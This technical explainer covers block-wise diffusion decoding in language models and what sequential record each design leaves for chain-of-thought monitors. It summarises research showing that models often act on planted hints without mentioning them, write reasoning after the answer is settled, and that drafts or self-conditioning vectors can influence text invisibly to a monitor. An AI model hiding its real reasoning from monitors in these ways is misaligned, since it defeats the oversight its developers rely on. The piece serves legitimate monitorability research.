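# Block-wise diffusion decoding and the sequential record of what a language model did

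## What record does left-to-right writing leave, and what does diffusion remove?

In block-wise diffusion decoding, a language model drafts a whole block of words at once, improves the draft over several passes, and then moves on to the next block. The method combines autoregressive generation, which writes strictly from left to right, with diffusion, which can fill in a text in any order. Engineers turned to diffusion mainly for speed. When a model writes from left to right, the text also records the order in which the model made its choices. Safety researchers have come to rely on that record, and diffusion removes much of it.

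### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The warning "Ice ahead, so drive slowly" comes to six tokens if each word and the comma count as one. An autoregressive model assigns such a sentence a probability by multiplying one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, including the user's prompt. For the warning, the product starts with the probability of "Ice", continues with the probability of "ahead" given "Ice", and ends with the probability of "slowly" given the five tokens before it.

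This is just the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sentences, and a product running from right to left would be equally valid. A model is autoregressive because its network computes these particular factors and its sampler uses them in this order. The network takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token and appends it, and the network runs again. A text of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand passes, which *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) lists as the main drawback of the approach.

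### Why monitors read the chain of thought

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning and flag signs of misuse or of an intention to deceive. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue for this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Their argument is based on the structure of the transformer, the network design used in nearly all frontier models.

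A transformer is a stack of layers. Within one pass, information moves up the stack, and across from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the sampler turns it into a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything. A sixty-layer network cannot finish a five-hundred-step calculation in one pass if each step depends on the one before and takes at least one layer. It has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

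It doesn't follow that people can understand what the model writes down. Here Korbak and colleagues rely on training: models learn language from human text, so by default they use words roughly as people do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, have since turned that assumption into conditions that a reviewer can check before training begins. A written token counts as a readable waypoint if the model learned to produce it from human-understandable material, if developers have not enlarged the set of possible outputs beyond such tokens, and if they have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Where all this holds, the longest unreadable stretch of computation in an entire chain of thought is no longer than one pass through the network. (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity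 of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, gave the length of that stretch its name, opaque serial depth.)

The argument covers only tasks that a model cannot do without writing. On easier tasks, as Korbak and colleagues concede, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to think out loud, which training could change. Even on a hard task, the model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. The argument also depends on the architecture not changing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though they think the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it.

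### Four properties of the record

The record that an autoregressive model leaves has four properties, and a different way of writing can lose some of them and keep others.

- Order: the model chooses each token after all the tokens in front of it, and with sight of those only.
- Finality: no later step revises a token.
- Completeness: whatever later steps build on, a reader who has the model can recompute from the text.
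- Resolution: each pass makes one choice, so no two choices share a step.

The written reasoning still may not show how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects the evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. Models usually picked C and justified it, but almost never mentioned the hint. In other cases, a model makes an error in its written working but still reaches the right answer, so the written working is not what produced the answer.

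How often this happens varies widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). These percentages depend on how acknowledgment is classified. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

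The order of the text is especially easy to over-interpret, because a model's answer may be settled before the model writes the reasoning for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this "post-hoc reasoning". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. The probes tried to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning, and a monitor tried to do the same from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than the monitor. The researchers then measured the difference in how quickly the two methods gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level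 science questions. So on hard questions, at least in that model, the text kept pace with the internal state. The contrast was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Left-to-right order lets a reader rule out some explanations for a token. When an autoregressive model writes "Ice", it has not yet written "slowly", so nothing in the network's input can depend on that later token. The model may already have been heading towards a conclusion about driving slowly, but that plan would have come from the prompt and the activations, not from a conclusion it had already written.

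The text is a complete record even though later passes do not work from the tokens alone. To save time, the network stores intermediate results for every earlier position in a KV cache and uses them to compute each new token. Attention in these models is causal, meaning the results for a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so a reader could derive everything in the cache from the text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out that the cache for a passage is therefore the same whether the network processes the passage alone or as the start of a longer text.

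When a server runs short of memory, it can discard the cache of an interrupted request and rebuild it later from the saved tokens. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of two standard ways to recover. Auditors can also feed a prompt and its finished output back into a trusted copy of the model, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does, and obtain the probabilities and activations for every position in a single pass. Over 98% of the tokens match the original output when the copy uses the same random seed.

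The remainder comes from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers in varying order, and the tiny differences that result sometimes change which token the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run a thousand times with no randomness in the sampling, gave eighty different outputs. They also point out that matching activations show only that a text and its activations are consistent. A dishonest provider could write any text and compute the activations afterwards.

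### Masked diffusion

During training, a diffusion model learns to restore text that a program has corrupted with noise. To generate text, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each denoising step. The tutorial *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of noise in common use. One replaces tokens with a placeholder, called the mask, and the other replaces them with random words.

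LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch, uses masks. Its response begins as a row of masks. At each denoising step the network predicts every masked token at once, and the sampler accepts some predictions and puts masks back over the rest. In going from noise level *t* to a lower level *s*, it masks a fraction *s/t* of the predictions again, usually those in which the model has least confidence. With six tokens and three equal steps, the levels are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The sampler masks four of six predictions again, then two of four, then none, so two tokens stay each time. An invented run, for a prompt that asks for a winter road sign, might go like this:

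| Denoising step | Text after the step | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | |
| 1 | □ □ □ □ drive slowly | order, resolution |
| 2 | □ □ , so drive slowly | order, resolution, completeness |
| 3 | Ice ahead , so drive slowly | order, resolution, completeness |

At step 1 the model writes the advice, "drive slowly", and only later adds the reason in front of it, though the finished sentence reads as an inference from ice to slow driving. With autoregressive text, the reader could have ruled out that "drive slowly" was written before "Ice". The record of step 1 is also less detailed, because one pass produces two tokens.

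Completeness holds at step 1, when the input is only the prompt and a known number of masks. It partly fails from step 2 on. The finished sentence still contains every word the network read at step 2, but it doesn't show which positions were masked. At two tokens per step, ninety different schedules lead to the same six words. Running the network over the finished sentence does not reveal which schedule was used, because LLaDA's attention is not causal. Each position draws on all the others, so the activations for the full sentence differ from those the network computed during decoding.

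Low resolution can also cause errors in the text itself, as step 3 shows. Suppose the model rates "Ice ahead" and "Roads icy" as equally good openings. An autoregressive model would draw the first word and then choose a second to match. A masked diffusion model that fills both positions in one step draws each word separately from the same input, so half the time it would produce "Roads ahead" or "Ice icy". Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as an example of the same fault. Samplers that accept only high-confidence tokens make such errors rarer.

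Finality remains after all three steps. In plain masked diffusion, a token doesn't change once the sampler accepts it. This helps preserve the record, but it also means the model can't correct an error such as "Roads ahead". Developers therefore often add remasking, which puts a mask back over an accepted token so that the model can revise it. With remasking, accepted tokens are no longer final.

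### Random-token diffusion

Uniform diffusion corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks. The training program keeps each token with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. As *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, nothing marks the corrupted positions, so the network has to evaluate every token. At each step it can keep a token or change it to any other, and *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) identifies this as the source of these models' ability to correct themselves. DiffusionGemma, Google's open diffusion model, uses uniform diffusion. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a token whose probability drops too low as the context changes is replaced by a new random one.

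The same road sign could then come about as follows:

| Denoising step | Text after the step | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp of violet nine the under | |
| 1 | Fog ahead , river seven cup | order, resolution, completeness |
| 2 | Fog ahead , so drive slowly | order, resolution, completeness |
| 3 | Ice ahead , so drive slowly | all four |

This run leaves a worse record than the masked one, although it looks more orderly because the reason comes before the advice. Each pass decides about all six positions together, so the record loses order and resolution from the start. It also loses completeness, because the network reads random words that the finished sentence does not contain. Losing "lamp" and "violet" probably matters little, but losing "Fog" matters because fog was the hazard on the page when the model chose "so drive slowly", and the model replaced it at step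 3. Someone who reads the finished sign will connect the advice with ice. If that person runs the model over the sign to check, the computation will also start from "Ice".

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about the real model. DiffusionGemma can change a token during denoising, and later tokens can influence earlier ones, without the finished text showing either. It also passes vectors from each step to the next alongside the tokens, a technique called self-conditioning, so even a saved copy of every row in the table would leave out part of what the next step used.

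Developers accept these losses because revision is useful. Sahoo and colleagues found that masked models predict text better at a given size, but their 1.7-billion-parameter uniform model beat its masked and autoregressive counterparts on GSM8K, a mathematics test, after fine-tuning. The losses are also limited in DiffusionGemma, which revises freely only within a canvas of 256 tokens and finishes and fixes each canvas before starting the next.

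## How do block diffusion models write text?

When a model finishes each block before it starts the next, its text regains left-to-right order at the scale of blocks. Developers can build this order into the network by training it on blocks. They can also impose it afterwards, by restricting the sampler of a model that learned to fill in whole texts. BD3-LM, a research model from 2025, and DiffusionGemma both have trained blocks, while LLaDA has an optional sampling mode that works in blocks. The finished texts look alike, but the networks had different things in view while they were writing. (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov had already built a semi-autoregressive model in 2022, SSD-LM, which ran diffusion on continuous vectors instead of tokens.)

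### BD3-LM: blocks in the training

In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) wanted a diffusion model that could write text of any length and reuse its earlier computations, as autoregressive models do. Most diffusion models can do neither. Their output length must be set before the first step, and because attention runs in both directions, each new token changes the network's results for all the others.

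BD3-LM is short for "block discrete denoising diffusion language model". It divides a text into $B$ blocks of equal length and gives the text this log-probability:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

Here $x^b$ is block number $b$, and $x^{<b}$ is everything before it. The formula is the chain rule again, with blocks in place of tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the road sign "Ice ahead, so drive slowly" is split into blocks of two tokens, the sum has three terms: one for "Ice ahead", one for ", so" given "Ice ahead", and one for "drive slowly" given the first four tokens.

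An autoregressive network can compute its factors directly, because it returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It could not do the same for blocks. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion different blocks of two. BD3-LM therefore handles each term with a diffusion process that starts from a block of masks and fills it in. The exact probability of a finished block would be a sum over all the routes by which the process could reach it, which is too expensive to compute, so Arriola and colleagues train the model on an upper bound instead. With masks as the noise, and a masking probability that rises evenly from 0 to 1, the bound is

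$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log p(x_i \mid x^b_t, x^{<b})\right]$$

For each block, the training program picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$, which gives the damaged block $x^b_t$. The network then predicts the masked tokens from the rest of the block and the undamaged blocks before it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noise levels and random masks. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the small number of masks at low noise levels. The bound is exact when a block is a single token and loosens as blocks grow.

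One network handles all the blocks, using block-causal attention. Each position can attend to every position in its own block, including later ones, and to all earlier blocks, but not to later blocks.

This makes training awkward. To practise on the second block, the network needs a damaged second block and a clean first one. To practise on the third, it needs the second block clean. So every block has to go through the network twice. Arriola and colleagues fit both trips into one pass by joining a damaged copy of the text to a clean copy and limiting who sees what:

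- A position in the damaged copy sees its own damaged block and the clean versions of earlier blocks.
- A position in the clean copy sees its own clean block and earlier clean blocks, and nothing damaged.

If the program masks "slowly" in the last block of the road sign, the network predicts it from "drive □" and the clean "Ice ahead , so". It has no access to the clean copy of the last block, which contains the answer. Doing this in one pass made training 20 to 25% faster than using two separate passes, though it still takes more compute than ordinary diffusion training (less than twice as much).

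The sampler starts with a block of masks and denoises it until no masks are left. The network then runs once more over the finished block and stores the results in the KV cache for use in later blocks. The sampler then appends a new block of masks. An accepted token never changes, so a block never needs more denoising steps than it has tokens.

This procedure does not fix the length of the text in advance. Arriola and colleagues trained the model on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and the longest of 500 samples was 9,982 tokens. SEDD, an older diffusion model without blocks, could not generate more than 1,024.

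### Why blocks of one token were hard to train

With blocks of one token, BD3-LM should be an ordinary autoregressive model. Each token is masked with probability $t$. When it is masked, the loss is the usual autoregressive loss multiplied by $1/t$. Otherwise the network has nothing to predict and the loss is zero. The factors $t$ and $1/t$ cancel, so the average loss is exactly the autoregressive loss.

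Arriola and colleagues nevertheless found a gap when they trained both kinds of model on the One Billion Words dataset. The autoregressive model reached a perplexity of 22.88, and BD3-LM only 25.56. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

The cause was variance in the training loss. At a noise level of 0.1, a token is left unmasked nine times out of ten and contributes nothing to the loss. The tenth time, its loss is multiplied by ten. Averaged across noise levels, only half the tokens are masked, so each update uses the loss from only half as much text. As a check, the researchers trained an autoregressive model with batches of randomly varying size. Its perplexity rose to 24.37, which accounts for a good part of the gap. They then trained BD3-LM with every token always masked. The variance of the loss fell from 1.52 to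 0.11, and the perplexity was 22.88, the same as the autoregressive model's before its batch size was varied.

That remedy doesn't carry over to larger blocks. The network has to work on partly filled blocks during generation, so it must train on them too. But the extremes are a poor use of training time, because a block with very few masks is too easy and a block with only masks has no neighbouring words to learn from. Arriola and colleagues therefore drew the masking rate from a narrower range and searched at regular intervals for the range with the least variance. Smaller blocks did best with heavier masking, with a range of 50 to 100% for blocks of four tokens, 30 to 80% for blocks of sixteen, and 0 to 50% for blocks of 128. For blocks of four, the variance fell from 23.65 to 8.28.

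Tuned schedules may mostly make training quicker, as their benefit to the model itself is less clear. In one comparison, after fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens, a tuned range improved perplexity by about one point for blocks of four. In another, after 10 billion tokens, the best range beat the full range by at most 0.14 points at any of the three block sizes.

### LLaDA: blocks in the sampler

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on whole texts, without dividing them into blocks. Its semi-autoregressive mode restricts only the sampler, which must fill every mask in the first block before moving to the second, and so on.

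Within a block, the sampler can use lowest-confidence remasking, the rule that puts masks back over the predictions the model is least sure of. Each candidate is the network's most likely token at a masked position, and its probability counts as the confidence. Tokens from earlier steps automatically get a confidence of 1, so they never lose their place. In theory the choice should be random, because the training masks were random, but Nie and colleagues found that choosing by confidence gave the base model better answers. (Anyone who works from their pseudocode should know that it contains a slip. It masks again as many positions as should have stayed filled. The main text has the rule the right way round.)

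In their comparison of remasking rules, Nie and colleagues set the answer length to 512 tokens, the number of steps to 256 and the block length to 32. That makes 16 blocks with 16 steps each, and two tokens per step. A run goes like this:

| Step | Masks before the step | What the sampler does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | keeps the 2 most confident of 32 candidates in block 1 |
| 2 | 510 | keeps 2 of the remaining 30 in block 1 |
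| 16 | 482 | fills the last 2 positions of block 1 |
| 17 | 480 | keeps 2 of 32 in block 2 |
| 256 | 2 | fills the last 2 positions of block 16 |

At step 1 the network makes a prediction for all 512 positions, and the sampler discards the 480 predictions outside the first block. *Keep the Lineages Alive (2026)* describes the same arrangement for masked models in general, in which predictions depend on the entire half-masked sequence but only positions in the current block can take a token. The sampler in that paper accepts every candidate above a confidence threshold, rather than a fixed number of candidates. If none qualifies, it accepts the one with the highest confidence.

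Each LLaDA pass processes the prompt and the whole answer, including finished blocks. Processing all 512 answer positions at each of 256 steps takes 131,072 position computations. A model built like BD3-LM, with the same blocks and number of steps, would process only 32 positions at a time. It would need 8,192 position computations for denoising and 512 more to store the finished blocks, about a fifteenth as many as LLaDA uses for the answer.

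LLaDA can't save this work, because its attention runs in both directions over the whole text. Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) note in *Blurring the Block Boundaries* that caches for such models are approximations, while block-trained models can store finished blocks exactly.

While LLaDA writes its first block, the network's input also includes the masks for the other fifteen blocks. These masks contain no words, but they show how much room is left. When the sampler is working on block 10, the tokens of block 1 are fixed, but the network still recomputes its internal representation of them at every step, taking the new text into account.

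Nie and colleagues adopted blocks to stop their instruction-tuned model from filling its answers with end-of-text tokens. They had padded short answers in the fine-tuning data with these tokens, and the model learned to predict them with great confidence. Without blocks, the confidence rule put far too many of them in the answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply. Blocks prevent the sampler from filling the end of the answer first. They made little difference to the base model, which was trained without such padding.

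The blocks are only a setting, so they can change from task to task. For their benchmarks, Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 tokens on GSM8K, 32 on the programming test HumanEval and 64 on GPQA. On the MATH test they used a single block as long as the answer, which is the same as using no blocks. They also ran as many steps as there were tokens, so the sampler filled one position at a time. A reader therefore needs the sampler's settings to know how far LLaDA followed left-to-right order when it wrote a text.

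### DiffusionGemma: a canvas of random tokens

According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma's developers started with an autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and retrained it on less than a tenth as many tokens as its original training used. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token.

The retraining had two stages. In the first, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks damaged with random tokens, given the clean text before them. After this stage, it wrote well only with many steps. Its results kept improving up to 192 steps for 256 tokens, which is close to one token at a time, and with 48 steps it often repeated itself. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while also training the model to reach them in fewer steps. The number of tokens per pass rose from 5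 to nearly 20.

The same weights do two jobs. As an encoder, the network reads the prompt and the finished canvases with causal attention and stores the results in the KV cache. As a decoder, it works on the current canvas with attention in both directions and consults the cache for everything earlier. One canvas then takes shape as follows:

1. The sampler fills 256 positions with random tokens and sets the self-conditioning vectors to zero.
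2. The network reads the canvas, the vectors and the cache, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position.
3. The sampler divides the scores by a temperature and turns them into probabilities.
4. The model computes new self-conditioning vectors from these probabilities.
5. The sampler draws a token for every position, accepts the draws at the positions where the network is most certain, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
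6. The process returns to the second step, until the predictions are stable or the network has made 48 passes.

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens the network already rates as most likely. Google DeepMind's schedule lowers the temperature linearly from 0.8 on the first pass to about 0.4 on the forty-eighth. If the network gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 62% and 38%, and a temperature of 0.4 changes them to 73% and 27%. Few canvases reach the forty-eighth pass. A typical one is finished after about twelve passes, when the temperature is still about 0.71.

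Self-conditioning keeps information that the canvas has no room for. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that represents it at the bottom of the network. After each pass, the model averages these embeddings at every position, weighted by the probabilities it has just computed, and sends the result through a small feed-forward network. On the next pass, as Engels and colleagues describe, the model adds the resulting vector to the embedding of whatever token is on the canvas. Suppose the network gives "Ice" 60% and "Fog" 40%. The canvas can hold only one of the two words, or a random token if the sampler rejects the position, but the vector contains a mixture of both. (Engels and colleagues could reduce these mixtures to a few tokens per position without hurting the model's performance.)

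### How the sampler decides what to keep

Like a masked model, DiffusionGemma can pair words that don't fit, such as "Roads ahead", within a single pass. Google DeepMind says two things help reduce these mismatches: self-conditioning and the rule for accepting tokens, which the company takes from work by Ben-Hamu and colleagues.

The rule relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network is about a position. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. The sampler ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy, $e_1 \le e_2 \le \dots$, and accepts the first $k$ of them, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

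$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} e_j \le 0.1$$

The sum stops at $k-1$, so it leaves out the most uncertain of the accepted positions. This looks like a mistake, but it follows from what the rule is meant to prevent. The danger in drawing tokens separately is that they depend on each other. A standard measure of that dependence is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the group as a whole. A group is always at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member, so its entropy is at least $e_k$. This gives

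$$\text{dependence} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j - H(\text{group}) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j - e_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} e_j$$

Tokens written at the same time can contradict each other only if the model is uncertain about at least two of them.

Take a canvas of just five positions on which the network currently favours the text "Roads icy, drive slowly". The entropies here are invented:

| Favoured token | Entropy | Sum of the entropies ranked before it | Result |
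|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.01 | 0 | accept |
| slowly | 0.02 | 0.01 | accept |
| drive | 0.05 | 0.03 | accept |
| icy | 0.30 | 0.08 | accept |
| Roads | 0.90 | 0.38 | replace with a random token |

The sampler accepts "icy", even though its entropy is three times the limit, because the entropies of the three positions ranked before it add up to only 0.08. For the first position, that sum is 0.38, which is over the limit, so the sampler overwrites the token there. The canvas might now read "lamp icy, drive slowly".

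On the next pass, the sampler redraws all five positions, including the four it has accepted. Suppose the network now gives "Ice" a high probability as the first word, with an entropy of 0.04. "Ice icy" makes no sense, so the entropy at the second position rises to 0.60. The other four entropies are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, which add up to 0.12. This total is over the limit, so the sampler withdraws "icy" and puts a random token in its place. One pass later, the canvas could read "Ice ahead, drive slowly".

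An accepted token can also change without being withdrawn, if the new draw at its position gives a different token. *RES (2026)* reports that accepted positions rarely change at the standard limit of 0.1 and change more often at higher limits.

The rule always accepts at least one token, because with $k=1$ the sum is empty. It also takes a lot of computation. To calculate the entropies, the sampler needs a probability for each of 262,144 vocabulary tokens at each of 256 positions, or 67 million numbers per pass. *The Hidden Cost of MoE Diffusion Decoding (2026)* points out that this work is negligible for an autoregressive sampler, which handles one position at a time.

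### How a canvas ends

The sampler stops early when the average entropy over the canvas is no more than 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as on the previous pass. Otherwise, it stops after 48 passes. Google DeepMind reports an average of about twelve passes, with fewer for code than for ordinary prose, and Engels and colleagues report twelve to sixteen.

The finished text consists of the most likely token at each position according to the last pass, which may not be the token on the canvas. The stopping rule is looser than the rule for accepting tokens. If 250 positions have an entropy of zero and the other six have 0.2 each, the average is below 0.005, so the process can stop. But the sampler would have accepted only one of those six, since two together already exceed the limit. A token can therefore end up in the finished text without the sampler ever having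 accepted it, and a log that lists only acceptances would omit it.

The network then encodes the finished canvas and adds the results to the KV cache, and the sampler starts the next canvas with 256 random tokens. Unlike BD3-LM, DiffusionGemma uses fully causal attention for this encoding, so the stored results for the tenth token depend only on the text before the canvas and the canvas's first ten tokens. They don't depend on the eleventh token, even though it may have influenced the choice of the tenth during denoising. The cache excludes earlier drafts and the self-conditioning vectors.

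So when DiffusionGemma writes a later canvas, it reads the earlier text the same way an ordinary Gemma model would. Its weights still work in the original autoregressive architecture, where they score between DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode and Gemma 4.

### Masked or uniform?

Published descriptions disagree about what kind of noise DiffusionGemma uses. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) call it a masked diffusion model and say a withdrawn position "returns to masked". *The Hidden Cost of MoE Diffusion Decoding* also classifies it as masked.

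Both are wrong on this point. Google DeepMind states that the model uses uniform diffusion "rather than masked diffusion", and its pseudocode draws random tokens from the whole vocabulary for the starting canvas and for every position the sampler rejects. Training uses the same kind of noise. Mann and colleagues, who ran the model, also list it under uniform diffusion.

The mistake barely affects Asaria and colleagues' measurements. They recorded which positions the sampler accepted at each call, and those decisions are the same whatever one calls the tokens in the remaining positions. The mistake matters more for anyone who reads a denoising log, because without the sampler's list of accepted positions, they have no sure way to tell random tokens from the draft.

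### Starting the next block early

Even a model trained to write in blocks can start the next block before finishing the current one. Mann and colleagues noticed that DiffusionGemma accepts few tokens per pass at the beginning and end of a canvas. On HumanEval+, a programming test, these slow stretches took up 40% of the steps but produced 17% of the tokens.

The B3 method starts drafting the next block before the current one is finished. It waits until the entropy at every position in the current block is below a threshold calculated from the tokens accepted so far. The model then processes both blocks in each pass. Block-causal attention hides the next block from the current one, so the current block develops as it would have alone. But the model drafts the next block using tokens in the current block that may still change, and the sampler has to correct any errors that result.

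B3 made DiffusionGemma 11.5% faster on average over ten benchmarks. It made the smaller version of LLaDA 2.1, a later LLaDA model with trained blocks, 14.5% faster. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, although DiffusionGemma lost 3.4 points on the mathematics test MATH500. With B3, the first draft of a block can depend on words from an earlier block that don't appear in the finished text. In standard DiffusionGemma, a draft can depend on such words only within the same canvas.

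### The three designs side by side

The term "semi-autoregressive" can mislead. Arriola and colleagues use it for block diffusion models, while Nie and colleagues use it for a way of sampling from a model that has no blocks. The table describes each design with its standard sampler, and therefore without B3.

| | BD3-LM | LLaDA, semi-autoregressive mode | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the block boundary lies | in the training and the attention mask | in the sampler only | in the training and the attention mask |
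| Block length | 4, 8 or 16 tokens in the main experiments | a setting; 32 in the worked example | 256 tokens |
| A new block starts as | masks | masks | random tokens |
| What the network sees to the right of the current block | nothing | the masks of all later blocks | nothing |
| What later blocks see of a finished block | stored results, computed once with attention in both directions inside the block | its tokens, which the network processes again at every step together with the later text | stored results, computed once with causal attention |
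| Can an accepted token change? | no | no | yes, until the canvas is finished |

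## What does a finished block guarantee to someone reading the record?

Suppose a model writes the road sign in blocks of three tokens, with "Ice ahead ," in the first block and "so drive slowly" in the second. A model trained on blocks, such as BD3-LM or DiffusionGemma, generates the first block without access to the second, and the sampler never returns to the first block after finishing it. The words "drive slowly" therefore can't have influenced the choice of "Ice". A reader can work this out from the finished sign and the position of the block boundary, without a denoising log.

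Block-wise decoding thus restores order and finality at the scale of blocks, but the record is much less detailed than an autoregressive model's. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the reader knows the order of only four canvases if DiffusionGemma wrote it, compared with 1,024 separate choices if an autoregressive model did. Completeness, which means that a reader can recompute from the text whatever later steps build on, depends on what the decoder carries from one block to the next.

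### What crosses the boundary

BD3-LM carries no intermediate denoising state into later blocks. It runs an extra pass over each finished block to compute the keys and values that later blocks attend to, and Arriola and colleagues treat these and the earlier tokens as equivalent inputs. Anyone with the model can recompute the keys and values from the tokens. They need to know where the blocks begin, because positions within a block attend to each other in both directions.

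A decoder could save time by skipping the extra pass and storing the results of the last denoising step. But that step's input still had masks, so the stored results would depend on which positions the model filled last, and the finished text doesn't show which those were. *Intent-Triggered Anchoring for Multi-Token Format Units in Parallel Decoding* (2026) describes a decoder called ECHO that avoids both the separate pass and this problem. ECHO sends the finished block through the network together with the next block, which is still all masks, and stores results only for the finished one. A decoder can still edit the finished block until that joint pass, but the edit can't draw on later text because the next block contains no words yet.

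DiffusionGemma also has to discard its self-conditioning vectors, which hold traces of words that never made it onto the canvas. If the vectors carried over to the next canvas, a rejected "Fog" could influence later text without leaving a mark on the finished words. The pseudocode in Google DeepMind's technical report prevents this by producing one canvas per run and starting each run with the vectors at zero. According to Engels and colleagues, only the canvas and these vectors pass from one denoising step to the next, so nothing else from the old canvas is left to carry over.

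For BD3-LM and DiffusionGemma with their standard samplers, the guarantee can take an exact form:

$$p(x^b \mid x^{<b}, \text{drafts of } x^{<b}) = p(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

A reader who has the finished text so far learns nothing more about the next block from seeing the drafts. If one run writes "Ice ahead ," directly and another first drafts "Fog ahead ," and then changes it to "Ice ahead ,", every possible second block has the same probability in both runs. Drafts can still matter indirectly, because the model may have chosen a surviving word to suit a draft that it later dropped. The dropped draft can then affect the next block only through the surviving word, which the reader can at least see.

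LLaDA's semi-autoregressive mode achieves a similar result without a cache. *Plan, Verify and Fill* (2026) states that later blocks must stay masked until the current one is complete, so at each boundary the network's input is the prompt, the finished blocks and mask tokens.

The model's input includes the remaining masks, so its output can depend on how much room is left. In a run with 512 positions and blocks of 32, the model starts block 10 with 288 finished tokens and 224 masks in view. It might cut an argument short because few masks remain, and a reader of the finished answer would not see that reason. But the number of masks depends on the user's settings, not on the model's drafts, so a reader who knows the answer length can restore the input exactly. If the server speeds LLaDA up with an approximate cache, knowing the answer length is no longer enough. Cached results may reflect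 the text as it stood several steps earlier, so the reader would also need to know when the server last refreshed them.

### How much order the boundaries restore

A simple count of token pairs, which is arithmetic and not a published measurement, gives an idea of the gain. A text of $N$ tokens contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If it consists of $N/L$ full blocks of $L$ tokens, each block contains $L(L-1)/2$ pairs, and the share of pairs that lie inside a single block is

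$$\frac{(N/L)\cdot L(L-1)/2}{N(N-1)/2} = \frac{L-1}{N-1}$$

Block boundaries show which of two tokens was finalized first only when the tokens are in different blocks. In a 1,024-token output, DiffusionGemma's canvas of 256 tokens leaves the order unknown for about 25% of pairs. With blocks of 32 tokens, the share is about 3%.

Length makes a large difference. In a response of 8,192 tokens, canvases of 256 leave only 3% of pairs open. A response that fits into one canvas has no internal boundary, so the order of all its pairs is open. A response of 300 tokens fills one canvas and 44 positions of a second, which leaves 75% open. (The formula assumes full blocks, so this case needs a separate count.)

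The share also makes the boundaries look more useful than they are, because most pairs in a long text are hundreds of tokens apart. Someone who checks an argument usually wants to know about closer pairs, such as a reason and the conclusion in the next sentence. For two tokens that are $d$ positions apart, with $d$ smaller than $L$, the share that falls inside one block is

$$\frac{N(L-d)}{L(N-d)}$$

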